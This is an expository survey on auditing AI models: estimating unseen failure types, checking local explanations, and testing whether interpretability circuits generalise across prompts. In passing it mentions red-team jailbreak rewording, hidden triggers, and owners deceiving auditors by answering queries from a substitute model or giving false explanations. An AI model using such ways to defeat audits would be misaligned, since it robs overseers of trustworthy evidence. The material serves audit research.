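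An auditor can also count only types of failure. Suppose 1,000 random conversations contain 30 failures, of which 18 share one cause and the other 12 each have a different cause. The failure rate is about 3%, and the chance that the next conversation fails in a new way is about 1.2%, so roughly 40% of future failures will be of types the auditor hasn't seen. Fixing all 13 known types should lower the failure rate to about 1.2%, provided each fix works for its whole type and breaks nothing else.

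These estimates are uncertain. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that, whatever the distribution of types, the missing mass $M$ satisfies

$$M\le\frac{N_1}{n}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 12 single sightings in 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the limit is about 17%. Bringing it within half a percentage point of the estimate would take about a million draws. The formula has to cover the worst possible distribution, and Bubeck and colleagues suspect that the true error is often much smaller when little remains unseen.

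Even so, the estimate is poor for the rare failures that worry auditors most. Suppose an auditor has seen every common failure mode many times, and the only other failure mode occurs once in 10,000 conversations. There is a 90% chance that this rare failure doesn't appear in a sample of 1,000. The estimate is then zero, although the missing mass is 0.01%. If the failure appears once, the estimate is 0.1%, although nothing is missing any more. As with importance sampling, the errors average out only over many audits.

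Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can guarantee a small error, relative to the missing mass, for every possible distribution. Their proof uses distributions in which the types become rarer very quickly. Two of these can produce identical samples while one has 1.4 times the missing mass of the other, so any estimator must be wrong about at least one. The theorem shows that accuracy depends on assumptions about the types nobody has seen. It doesn't show that estimates are usually bad, and the error it guarantees is tiny. The Good-Turing estimate does have a small relative error in large samples when there is a large supply of rare types, as with the words of a language. It is an open question whether AI failures are like that, and the answer could differ between a chatbot's factual mistakes and its hidden triggers.

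Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same idea to predict failures from training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been trained to imitate text, the first stage of training, to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen, and the number that appear once can be used to estimate how many are missing from the data. A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing.

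The estimate depends heavily on how the auditor defines a type. If every differently worded answer is its own type, nearly all types will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the only types are "harmful" and "harmless", the estimate falls to zero as soon as the auditor has seen each twice. Two auditors could read the same 1,000 conversations, group the failures differently, and report 0.3% and 3%. An auditor should therefore fix the grouping rules before looking at the results. It also helps to check how much the estimate changes under other reasonable rules.

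The draws also have to be random and come from the same population as the future inputs. A red team that keeps returning to attacks that worked will mostly see the same few failures. It will record few failures that appear only once, so the formula will make its search look nearly complete.

Software testers face this difficulty in *fuzzing*, where a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme and colleagues apply the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing by treating, for example, each part of the code that an input reaches as a type. If every new bug required reaching new code, the chance of reaching new code would be an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. But a bug can also be in code that earlier inputs ran without trouble, so this limit again depends on the uniformity assumption. Many fuzzers also create new inputs by altering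 those that recently reached something new, so the draws don't come from one fixed distribution.

The estimate may be more useful for deciding where to look next. Bubeck and colleagues started from a problem faced by electricity operators, who have perhaps tens of minutes to find dangerous faults among more than 100,000 possible ones. The operators have several generators of test cases, which tend to find different dangers. The researchers' method, Good-UCB, estimates each generator's chance of producing a new danger by counting only the dangers seen once across all the generators. It adds a bonus for generators with few draws so far, because their estimates are the least certain, and then draws from the generator with the highest total.

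In one simulation, the share of dangerous cases ranged from 0.8% to 51.2% across seven generators, and Good-UCB found new dangers clearly faster than taking turns among them. Taking turns would need 1.75 times as many draws as Good-UCB to reduce the unseen dangers to 0.4% on every generator, according to formulas that Bubeck and colleagues derive for very large sets of cases. Their proofs assume that no two generators can find the same danger, but Good-UCB also beat taking turns in a simulation where generators overlapped.

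An AI auditor could use the same method to divide a budget between, say, a program that rewords old jailbreaks, a model that imitates ordinary users, and a person who writes prompts by hand. When all three stop producing new kinds of failure, the auditor has a good reason to stop using them or to build a fourth. A failure that none of the three can produce adds nothing to the count of failures seen only once, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

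## How far beyond its own case does an explanation reach?

An explanation of one case might tell an auditor what the model does in similar cases. Suppose a bank explains that its model refused a loan because the applicant earns under 20,000 euros a year and owes over 10,000. If the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions, the auditor has learned about all of them from one case. How useful the explanation is depends on how many applicants meet the conditions and how often the model refuses them.

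### A region and a rule

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation of a model $f$ at an input $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. $R_x$ is a region that contains $x$, and $g_x$ is a simple rule meant to give the same outputs as $f$ in that region. The paper considers models that sort lists of $d$ numbers into two classes.

Anchors fits this form directly. Its region is a box, such as "income under 20,000 and debts over 10,000", and its rule gives every input in the box the same output. Gradient methods measure how the model's output responds to tiny changes in each feature, which amounts to a linear rule inside a small ball around $x$. LIME also fits a linear rule near the input. But gradient and LIME explanations often don't specify how far the rule should hold.

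Shapley-value methods such as SHAP don't fit the definition. They take the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output and divide it among the features. They do this by averaging the model's outputs over many artificial inputs that combine some of this case's features with features from other cases. The result is a list of contributions that doesn't specify a region or a rule to apply to the next case.

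For an explanation that does have a region and a rule, let $x'$ be a random input from the population. The *local loss* is the share of the region in which the rule gives the wrong output:

$$L(x)=\Pr[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x]$$

The *local mass* is the region's share of the population, and the *locality* $\lambda$ is the smallest local mass of any explanation:

$$\Lambda(x)=\Pr[x'\in R_x],\qquad \lambda=\inf_x\Lambda(x)$$

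If 2% of applicants fit the bank's description and the model approves 5% of them, the explanation has a local mass of 2% and a local loss of 5%. A region that contained only $x$ would have no loss, but it would add nothing to the output the auditor already has. If the region covered the whole population, an accurate rule could replace the model.

The auditor judges all the explanations together by the share of inputs whose local loss is at least a chosen threshold $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this share the *explainability loss*. They prefer it to an average because a few terrible explanations could give the same average as many mediocre ones.

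### Checking explanations against random cases

Companies have reasons to make their explanations look good. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine job applicants who distrust the company that screened them and who pool their applications, decisions and explanations. An auditor of this pool sees only its $n$ random cases and can't choose new inputs or look inside the model.

The natural check is to take one explained case, find other cases in its region and count how often the rule gives the wrong output for them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do this with one part of the data supplying the explanations and the rest serving to check them. The number of cases that is sure to be enough is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

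$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_2$ is the error the auditor will accept in the estimated share, and $\epsilon_1$ is the relative error allowed in the threshold. With $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ both at 0.1, the auditor has to distinguish a local loss of 10% from one of 9% or 11%, which takes roughly 10,000 cases inside the region. If the locality is one in a million, the narrowest region receives one case per million draws, so the auditor needs about ten billion cases, each with an explanation. Including the constants and logarithms raises this to about a trillion, for $\epsilon_2=0.1$ and 95% confidence. With a locality of 1%, the figure without constants and logarithms is about a million.

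An auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions, instead of trying to find many cases in each one, may be unable to determine the explainability loss. Suppose every explanation at company A is wrong for 10% of its region, while at company B half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong for 20% of their regions. With a threshold of 15%, the explainability loss is zero at A and 50% at B. But an auditor who finds only one other case in each region will see the explanations fail 10% of the time at both companies.

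Two further cases per region would reveal the difference, because both cases would contradict the rule 1% of the time at A and 2% of the time at B. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct more elaborate pairs that produce identical evidence until many cases fall into the same region, which takes far more data than getting two cases there. With a million equally likely regions, two cases will probably share a region after about 1,200 draws, but it takes about five million draws before any region is likely to hold twenty.

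They use this construction to prove a lower bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two tolerances. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When the tolerances are small, the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grow roughly as one over the locality, just as in the upper bound. The explanations in the proof are as simple as they could be, with boxes for regions and the same output everywhere in each box.

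Both bounds grow this way, but their values are far apart. The lower bound holds only for tolerances below 1/48, so it doesn't apply to the ten-billion example. At tolerances of 0.01 and a locality of one in a million, the constants in the proof give a minimum of only about 13,000 cases. The checking procedure would need about 180 trillion, including constants and logarithms, with $\gamma$ still at 0.1 and 95% confidence. The theorem becomes a serious obstacle mainly when explanations are much narrower than one in a million.

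It is also a worst-case result, so some models and explanations may be easier to check. It covers only auditors who see random cases, not those with access to the model's internals. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend such access but don't work out what kind would be enough. Their conclusion that groups of users can "never" guarantee trust without it seems too strong, because their own upper bound implies that users can check broad explanations. Even a successful check would show only that the rules match the outputs. A bank could explain its refusals by postcode when its model uses ethnicity, and if the two nearly coincide, the local loss will be low.

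### Narrow regions in many dimensions

How narrow an explanation has to be depends on the shape of the model's decision boundary. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which every input lies on one of three nested spheres, with equal probability for each. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. The explanation must be a linear rule that applies inside a ball, as with gradient methods.

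In a large ball the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. In a small ball they are nearly flat, but the ball contains hardly any of the population. For any input on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the ball's inputs or the ball contains at most

$$3^{1-d}$$

of the population. At $d=5$ that is 1 in 81, at $d=10$ about 1 in 20,000, and at $d=20$ less than one in a billion. With the same tolerances as before, checking explanations that narrow would take about 12 trillion cases, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

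This population is artificial, and its spheres lie extremely close together. In 20 dimensions, the gap between the outer two is less than a millionth of their radius. There is less evidence about real explanation methods. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that explanations of image classifiers usually highlight pixels in one picture, and doubt that the implied linear rule would work for almost any other natural picture. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. They accept that Anchors, which looks for large boxes, can give explanations worth auditing when the data is a table with few columns.

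Locality can also understate how far most explanations reach, because a single very narrow explanation can make it tiny. If 95% of a bank's explanations each covered 1% of applicants, an auditor could check those and report separately that the other 5% were too narrow to assess.

### Do identical explanations go with identical predictions?

An auditor can also compare cases that received exactly the same explanation, which doesn't require knowing any regions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines *consistency* as the probability that two such cases also get the same prediction. Its second measure, *sufficiency*, also counts cases that the explanation applies to but that received a different one. If the explanation for labeling a photograph "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, sufficiency is how often the model gives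 that label to photographs with a zebra, including those whose own explanation mentions a baobab tree.

Both measures require explanations that recur. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator compares each case with the others that share its explanation and scores a case with no match as zero, so the auditor needs a sample comparable in size to the number of different explanations. In a test with decision trees, which reach each prediction by a series of yes-or-no questions, the true consistency was 100%, but for a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 90%.

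Consistency can't be checked if no explanation recurs. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can then give identical results on every finite sample even though one is 100% consistent and the other 50%. They also tested a method that explains the classification of a film review by highlighting all its words. This method is perfectly consistent by definition, but its estimated consistency was zero because every explanation was unique. The estimate was 0.69 for highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model and 0.37 for always highlighting the first word.

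SHAP passes this test in theory. Its contributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two cases with identical contributions must have the same prediction. In practice, the contributions are long decimals that almost never match. On a set of census records, the estimated consistency was 0.02 with the original numbers and 0.95 with the numbers rounded to one decimal place. Rounding can make the check possible, but it changes what the auditor is checking, and on a dataset of chess positions the same rounding left the estimate at zero.

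The results also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors was the most consistent method in one group, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other. An auditor therefore can't assume a method that did well on test data will do equally well in use.

### Auditors who choose their inputs

An auditor who can send the model any input avoids much of this difficulty. Random cases rarely land in a narrow region, but an auditor who knows where the region is can query many inputs inside it. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use such queries to find the largest box around a case in which its explanation stays accurate. They query inputs inside a box, then enlarge the box if the explanation holds for all of them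 or shrink it if the explanation fails for any.

In one test by Dhurandhar and colleagues, the explanation was slightly wrong about every feature. These errors add up, so the box in which the explanation was accurate enough had a half-width of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, or 0.1 with ten features. If the population were spread evenly between −2 and 2 on each feature, the box would contain about one input in ten trillion, and an auditor drawing cases at random would almost certainly never see a second input from it. Dhurandhar and colleagues found the correct size in under half a second by querying 10,000 inputs for each candidate box.

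On data about applications for home-equity credit, explaining a few cases and reusing each explanation for other cases in the same box took less than 20% of the queries needed to run LIME on every case. A box may still contain exceptions. If none of 10,000 queries spread evenly through a box is an exception, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the share of exceptions, at 95% confidence. Real applicants may not be spread evenly through the box, so exceptions could be more common among them.

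*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses explanations to audit the model itself. The auditor checks whether the model is sensitive to a feature such as gender, meaning that changing only that feature sometimes changes the output. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in gender. By the rule of three, if one such pair in 1,000 gets different outputs, testing about 3,000 pairs gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one.

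An auditor who gets explanations may need far fewer queries. Yadav and colleagues assume that the auditor chooses every query, knows what kind of model they are auditing, and gets truthful answers.

| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case | Queries in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nearest input with the other output | 1 | Not tested |
| Linear | Anchor | About as many as without explanations | Less than half as many on census data |
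| Decision tree | The questions that led to the output | Grows with the size of the tree | 2 to 54 on average, for trees of 119 to 4,196 nodes |

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The nearest input with the other output, called a *counterfactual*, always lies along the direction of the weights from the original input. If the two inputs differ in income and debt but not in gender, the weight on gender is zero, so the auditor knows after one query that gender doesn't affect the model's output for anyone.

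Anchors are less useful in the worst case because an anchor's box may contain only inputs whose outputs the auditor could already have worked out. In the experiments, each query had a box of fixed size around it, and the auditor got extra labelled examples from the box without making more queries.

For a decision tree, the auditor checks whether gender appears among the questions that led to an output. If not, the auditor changes another feature to reach a new part of the tree. On credit data, auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. But every tree in these experiments used the feature being checked, so the auditor could stop on finding it. Explanations speed up the audit much less in the worst case, when a tree never uses gender, because the auditor has to visit every branch to rule it out.

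Much depends on the assumption that the owner is truthful. If the owner answers every query from a different, better-behaved model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect the substitution from the answers, and they suggest that a trusted third party hold the model. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can test an anchor by querying random inputs in its box. Estimating the share of exceptions within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 queries. Testing random pairs for a feature that matters in 1% of them takes only about 300 pairs, so an auditor who distrusts the owner should ignore the anchors and test directly.

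### Why the results are compatible

In *XAudit*, one explanation can settle a question about a whole model because the auditor takes each explanation as true and asks one question about a model of a known, simple kind. Billions of explanations may be too few for Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor, who has to find out whether the explanations are true, knows nothing about the model, and can't choose the inputs.

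Knowing what kind of model it is does much of the work. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a follow-up partly by the same researchers as the hardness result, make this precise. Start with the set of all models that the auditor considers possible. Learning one output narrows the set to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give that output. Learning the explanation as well narrows it to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. They call an explanation informative if

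$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well the best model in a set can match random labels on $n$ random inputs. An uninformative explanation leaves the remaining models as flexible as before.

If the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it everywhere. If it can also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at one input can reflect only a wiggle, and the explanation becomes uninformative even though the model is still almost linear. SHAP has a similar limit, even though it averages over much of the population. It is informative for decision trees of limited depth but uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because these can change their output in arbitrarily small regions.

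An anchor without exceptions covers a whole region of inputs. It is informative whatever the model, because it rules out every model that behaves differently anywhere in the box that matters. The nearest counterfactual also covers a region, since no closer input can have the other output, and this makes it informative for trees of any depth. But practical programs usually return a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. For trees of any depth, such a counterfactual gives the auditor one more labelled input but is uninformative as an explanation.

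An anchor with even a few exceptions is uninformative for trees of any depth, because the exceptions could be at any inputs the auditor might name. This standard for being informative is stricter than an auditor needs to estimate failure rates. If 1% of the inputs in an anchor's box are exceptions, a random input from the box will follow the rule 99% of the time, however complicated the model is. The auditor can therefore estimate how often the model behaves in a certain way, but can't exclude a rare failure.

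Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses unless the developer also gives an assurance that the model is simple or that the explanation changes little for nearby inputs. Such an assurance would restore much of the information, but somebody would have to check it. This would be hard for a language model, because a harmless rewording can change the query risk enormously. A traced computation for one prompt usually doesn't come with a region of nearby prompts where it also holds.

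### Proving that an explanation is genuine

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) respond to the hardness result by removing the need to pool cases. They argue that consistency checks rely on customers, who can't realistically collect enough explanations. In their system, the bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes its model without revealing it. The bank then sends a *zero-knowledge proof* with each decision. The proof lets the customer check, without seeing the committed model, that it produced the output and that the bank computed the LIME explanation correctly.

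For small neural networks on three standard datasets, making a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. The proof prevents a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, a deception that would stay hidden however many truthful-looking answers the bank gave. It also lets a single customer check a single case.

A correctly computed explanation can still be a poor one. LIME fits the best linear rule it can near the input, but the proof doesn't show that this rule is accurate or covers many other cases. If the input is far from any change in the model's output, all the nearby samples may have the same output, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. Yadav and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which finds the nearest change it can and explains the model there. That explanation may be more useful to the customer,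 but the region it covers may not include the customer's own case.

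## Do mechanisms found on sampled prompts hold on other prompts?

Researchers find a circuit by studying a limited set of prompts, but they usually present it as the way a model does a whole task, such as working out who received a gift. An auditor relying on the circuit needs to know whether the model works the same way on prompts outside that set.

### How researchers find a circuit

Take the prompt "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. They use *activation patching* to test which parts of the model matter for it:

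1. Run the model on this "clean" prompt and record what each part of the network sends to the others.
2. Do the same with a "corrupted" prompt that contains different names.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace what one part sends with the recording from the corrupted run, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" changes.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the result as a score. Let $M_e(x)$ be what connection $e$ carries on prompt $x$, and let $Y(x,m)$ be the model's preference for the right answer to $x$ when $e$ carries $m$. With $x'$ as the corrupted prompt, the score is

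$$S(e,x,x')=Y(x,M_e(x'))-Y(x,M_e(x))$$

Researchers average this score over many pairs of prompts and then *prune* the network, either by keeping the connections with the largest average effects or by removing connections one by one as long as the output hardly changes. The remaining connections form the circuit. To check the circuit, researchers hold all connections outside it at their corrupted values and compare the output with the full model's. Patching tens of thousands of connections separately is slow, so many researchers estimate the scores from gradients. A common method is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients).

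The choice of prompts affects every step. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the names, any part that deals only with the shop or the drink sends the same thing in both runs and scores zero. Averaging also lowers the scores of parts that matter on only a few prompts. A connection with an effect of 10 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest has an average effect of 0.1, so it ranks below one with an effect of 0.2 on every prompt. Pruning may then remove the connection that causes a rare failure.

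### Tracing a single prompt

An *attribution graph* traces one prompt at a time, as in Lindsey and colleagues' trace from Dallas through Texas to Austin. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to build one. Researchers first train *transcoders*, which imitate some of the network's layers using a small number of active features. They then run the prompt and freeze the attention patterns, the scaling factors and each feature's on-off state at their values for that prompt, so that each feature affects later features in proportion to its strength. They calculate these effects, drop the weakest links and interpret the rest by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the "error nodes" added to the graph to represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

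Freezing ties the graph to its prompt, and the graph also depends on which result the researchers choose to explain. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) consider a prompt that quotes a toxic message from a harassment report, which a model may safely continue with "removed". They built one graph for the model's next word and another for its internal representation of toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features found only in the next-word graph changed the next word every time but barely affected the toxicity score. Switching off those found only in the toxicity graph cut the score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. An auditor who traced only the output could miss that the model had recognised the toxic message. Across prompts, the graphs shared a core of features and differed outside it.

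### Circuits from different samples

Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated patching scores exactly for GPT-2 Small, a connection's score typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With a gradient-based estimate, the variation was often larger than the average.

They then tested how much this affects the finished circuit by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing each dataset 100 times from its own examples and rerunning the search each time. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across their models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The circuits for Llama-3.2-1B varied more than those for the much smaller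 GPT-2 Small.

The index was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). This might suggest that wording matters less than which examples are in the sample, though the averages cover different tasks because the researchers paraphrased prompts for only two of the three.

The search settings can matter even more. In one task, the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. For an instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with three in common. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly the better description.

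Better estimates can remove some of this instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG combines its gradients. When they repeated the search on new samples, the circuits were at least as stable as those from the original method and matched the full model about as well.

### One task, several templates

Even with better estimates, circuits still differed when the prompts were reworded. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within a group but hardly at all between groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks and in another small model, Pythia-160M.

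Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal" because people can phrase the task in endless ways. They also tried models trained to use very few connections, hoping they would handle all templates with one circuit. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may simply have been reusing the same parts for several purposes.

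An unlimited number of templates could still share a limited number of circuits. In the verb experiment, the circuits for several templates fell into two groups. An auditor could treat each group as a type and use the Good-Turing formula to estimate how often a new prompt will use a new type. If 500 random prompts from real use included five whose circuits resembled no others, about 1% of future prompts would use a type of circuit the auditor hadn't seen. As with types of failure, the estimate would depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same type.

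*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that makes it practical to trace many prompts separately because it needs only one run per prompt and no corrupted prompt. ACC++ examines *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information between words. When a head attends strongly to a word, the method lists the *signals*, or small pieces of information, that the head received from earlier parts of the model. It removes the most influential signals one after another until the attention falls below a threshold. It then treats the removed signals as the cause of the attention and traces where they came from.

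On the IOI task, the circuits formed distinct families. In GPT-2 Small, the family depended on the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"), while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording. The same head could receive different signals in different families, so the model was identifying the right name in different ways. When Franco and colleagues repeated the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but often with signals specific to one language. A diagram showing only which components were involved would have missed many of these differences.

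### Different circuits can do the same computation

Two circuits can also differ even when the model works the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must answer D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They searched for circuits three times in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

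Circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which suggests some specialisation. In the largest model, however, the overlap was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands, so repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one frequency band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others, so their benefit was not specific to that band's words. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every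 model above 70 million parameters.

Another test, an *interchange intervention*, doesn't depend on the circuits. The researchers recorded the model's internal state while it processed a sequence of rare words, then inserted that state into a run on common words. They did the same for every other pair of frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output matched the answer for the sequence the state came from at least 94% of the time. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

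Finding no difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. The symbol at the start determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. By switching off groups of parts, they confirmed that six models used different routes for the two rules, then ran their search on both.

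| | Copying words of different frequency | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeat searches on one kind of prompt | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between different kinds of prompt | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit of one kind's extra connections on other kinds, as a share of the benefit on its own | 81% to 97% | −6% |

Low overlap between the circuits found on two kinds of prompt can't alone show that the model uses two mechanisms, because circuits from two searches on the same kind of prompt may overlap just as little. It is better evidence if the connections found in only one circuit don't help on the other kind of prompt, or if swapping internal states between the two kinds of prompt breaks the computation.

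These tests must include only the connections that the search selected. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection from any part of the circuit, which can make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy by themselves and about 97% with the extra outgoing connections.

The results of Makou and colleagues are compatible with those on templates. The copying rule stays the same however common the words are, but a model may need another way of finding the answer when the order of the names changes. Wu and colleagues rely mostly on overlap to show that templates use different circuits, but they also report a case in which a patch meant to encourage plural verbs, using a circuit found on one prompt, encouraged singular verbs on another. Franco and colleagues examined the signals,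 but Makou and colleagues did not. To settle the question for templates, researchers would have to test whether each template's circuit works on the others.

A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a circuit found on easy prompts will work on hard ones. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The search had left out connections that mattered more for rare words. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, circuits again worked well across frequency bands, but in four of the five models, those found on common words transferred better than those found on rarer words.

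Makou and colleagues could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Their tests would almost certainly miss a different mechanism that took over on one copying prompt in 10,000.

### Parts that serve every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether a task's circuit recurs across prompts and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification (IOI) and school science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of the model's parts that mattered most. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of its prompts.

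The results depended on the size of the model parts that made up a circuit. When the parts were attention heads and whole layers of neurons, a task's circuit typically covered 89% of the parts selected for a single prompt. But switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, switching off a task's own neurons did far more damage than switching off another task's, but those neurons typically covered only 4% of the ones selected for a single prompt.

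These figures are for EAP-IG. Li and Subramani also scored parts with another method, RelP. For the larger parts, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

The same large parts of a model may be active whenever it refuses a dangerous request without being a mechanism specific to refusal. If they are just as important for addition, an auditor who sees them active on a new prompt learns very little about whether the model will refuse. Single neurons may be more informative, but most of those involved in one refusal may not be involved in the next.

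### Average and worst-case faithfulness

Researchers measure how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour by its *faithfulness*. Let $Q_{\text{model}}$ be the change in the full model's preference between the corrupted and clean prompts, and let $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ be the change when only the circuit works normally. Faithfulness is

$$\Phi=\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, but an average of 1 can be misleading, because a circuit that produces half the effect on half the prompts and 1.5 times the effect on the other half also averages 1.

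Measuring how often the circuit and the model agree avoids this cancellation but can still miss rare failures. Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the model on 99.9% of prompts, and the model fails on one prompt in 10,000. The circuit disagrees with the model on 10 prompts in 10,000, so every failure could be among those disagreements, and an auditor who fully understood the circuit might still not know why the model fails.

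uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits matched their models worst. For each circuit they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. They measured the difference between circuit and model by KL divergence, which is zero when both give every possible next word the same probability.

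| Circuit | Average divergence | 99.9th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Completing a program's documentation | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

A divergence of 5.15 means that the words the model favours are typically about 170 times as likely under the model as under the circuit. At 14.64 the factor is about two million.

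The worst IOI prompts often involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Since the dataset had only eight possible gifts, other objects might have produced larger mismatches. The year circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

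This was a stricter test than the circuits' original one. In the original IOI data, the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the names, but here the place and the gift could differ too, so parts outside the circuit could introduce more misleading information. In seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation task, the same corrupted prompt led the circuit to predict "file", which wasn't in the clean prompt. The original test could easily have missed this because it drew corrupted prompts from a narrower set.

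The measure itself can also produce bad scores on single prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme faithfulness scores usually came from prompts on which the model had almost no preference. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21 instead of 1, although the two changes differ by just 0.2. They therefore consider most of this variation harmless. That explanation doesn't directly apply to the KL results, which aren't divided by a small effect. An auditor should look at the size of the gap as well as the ratio.

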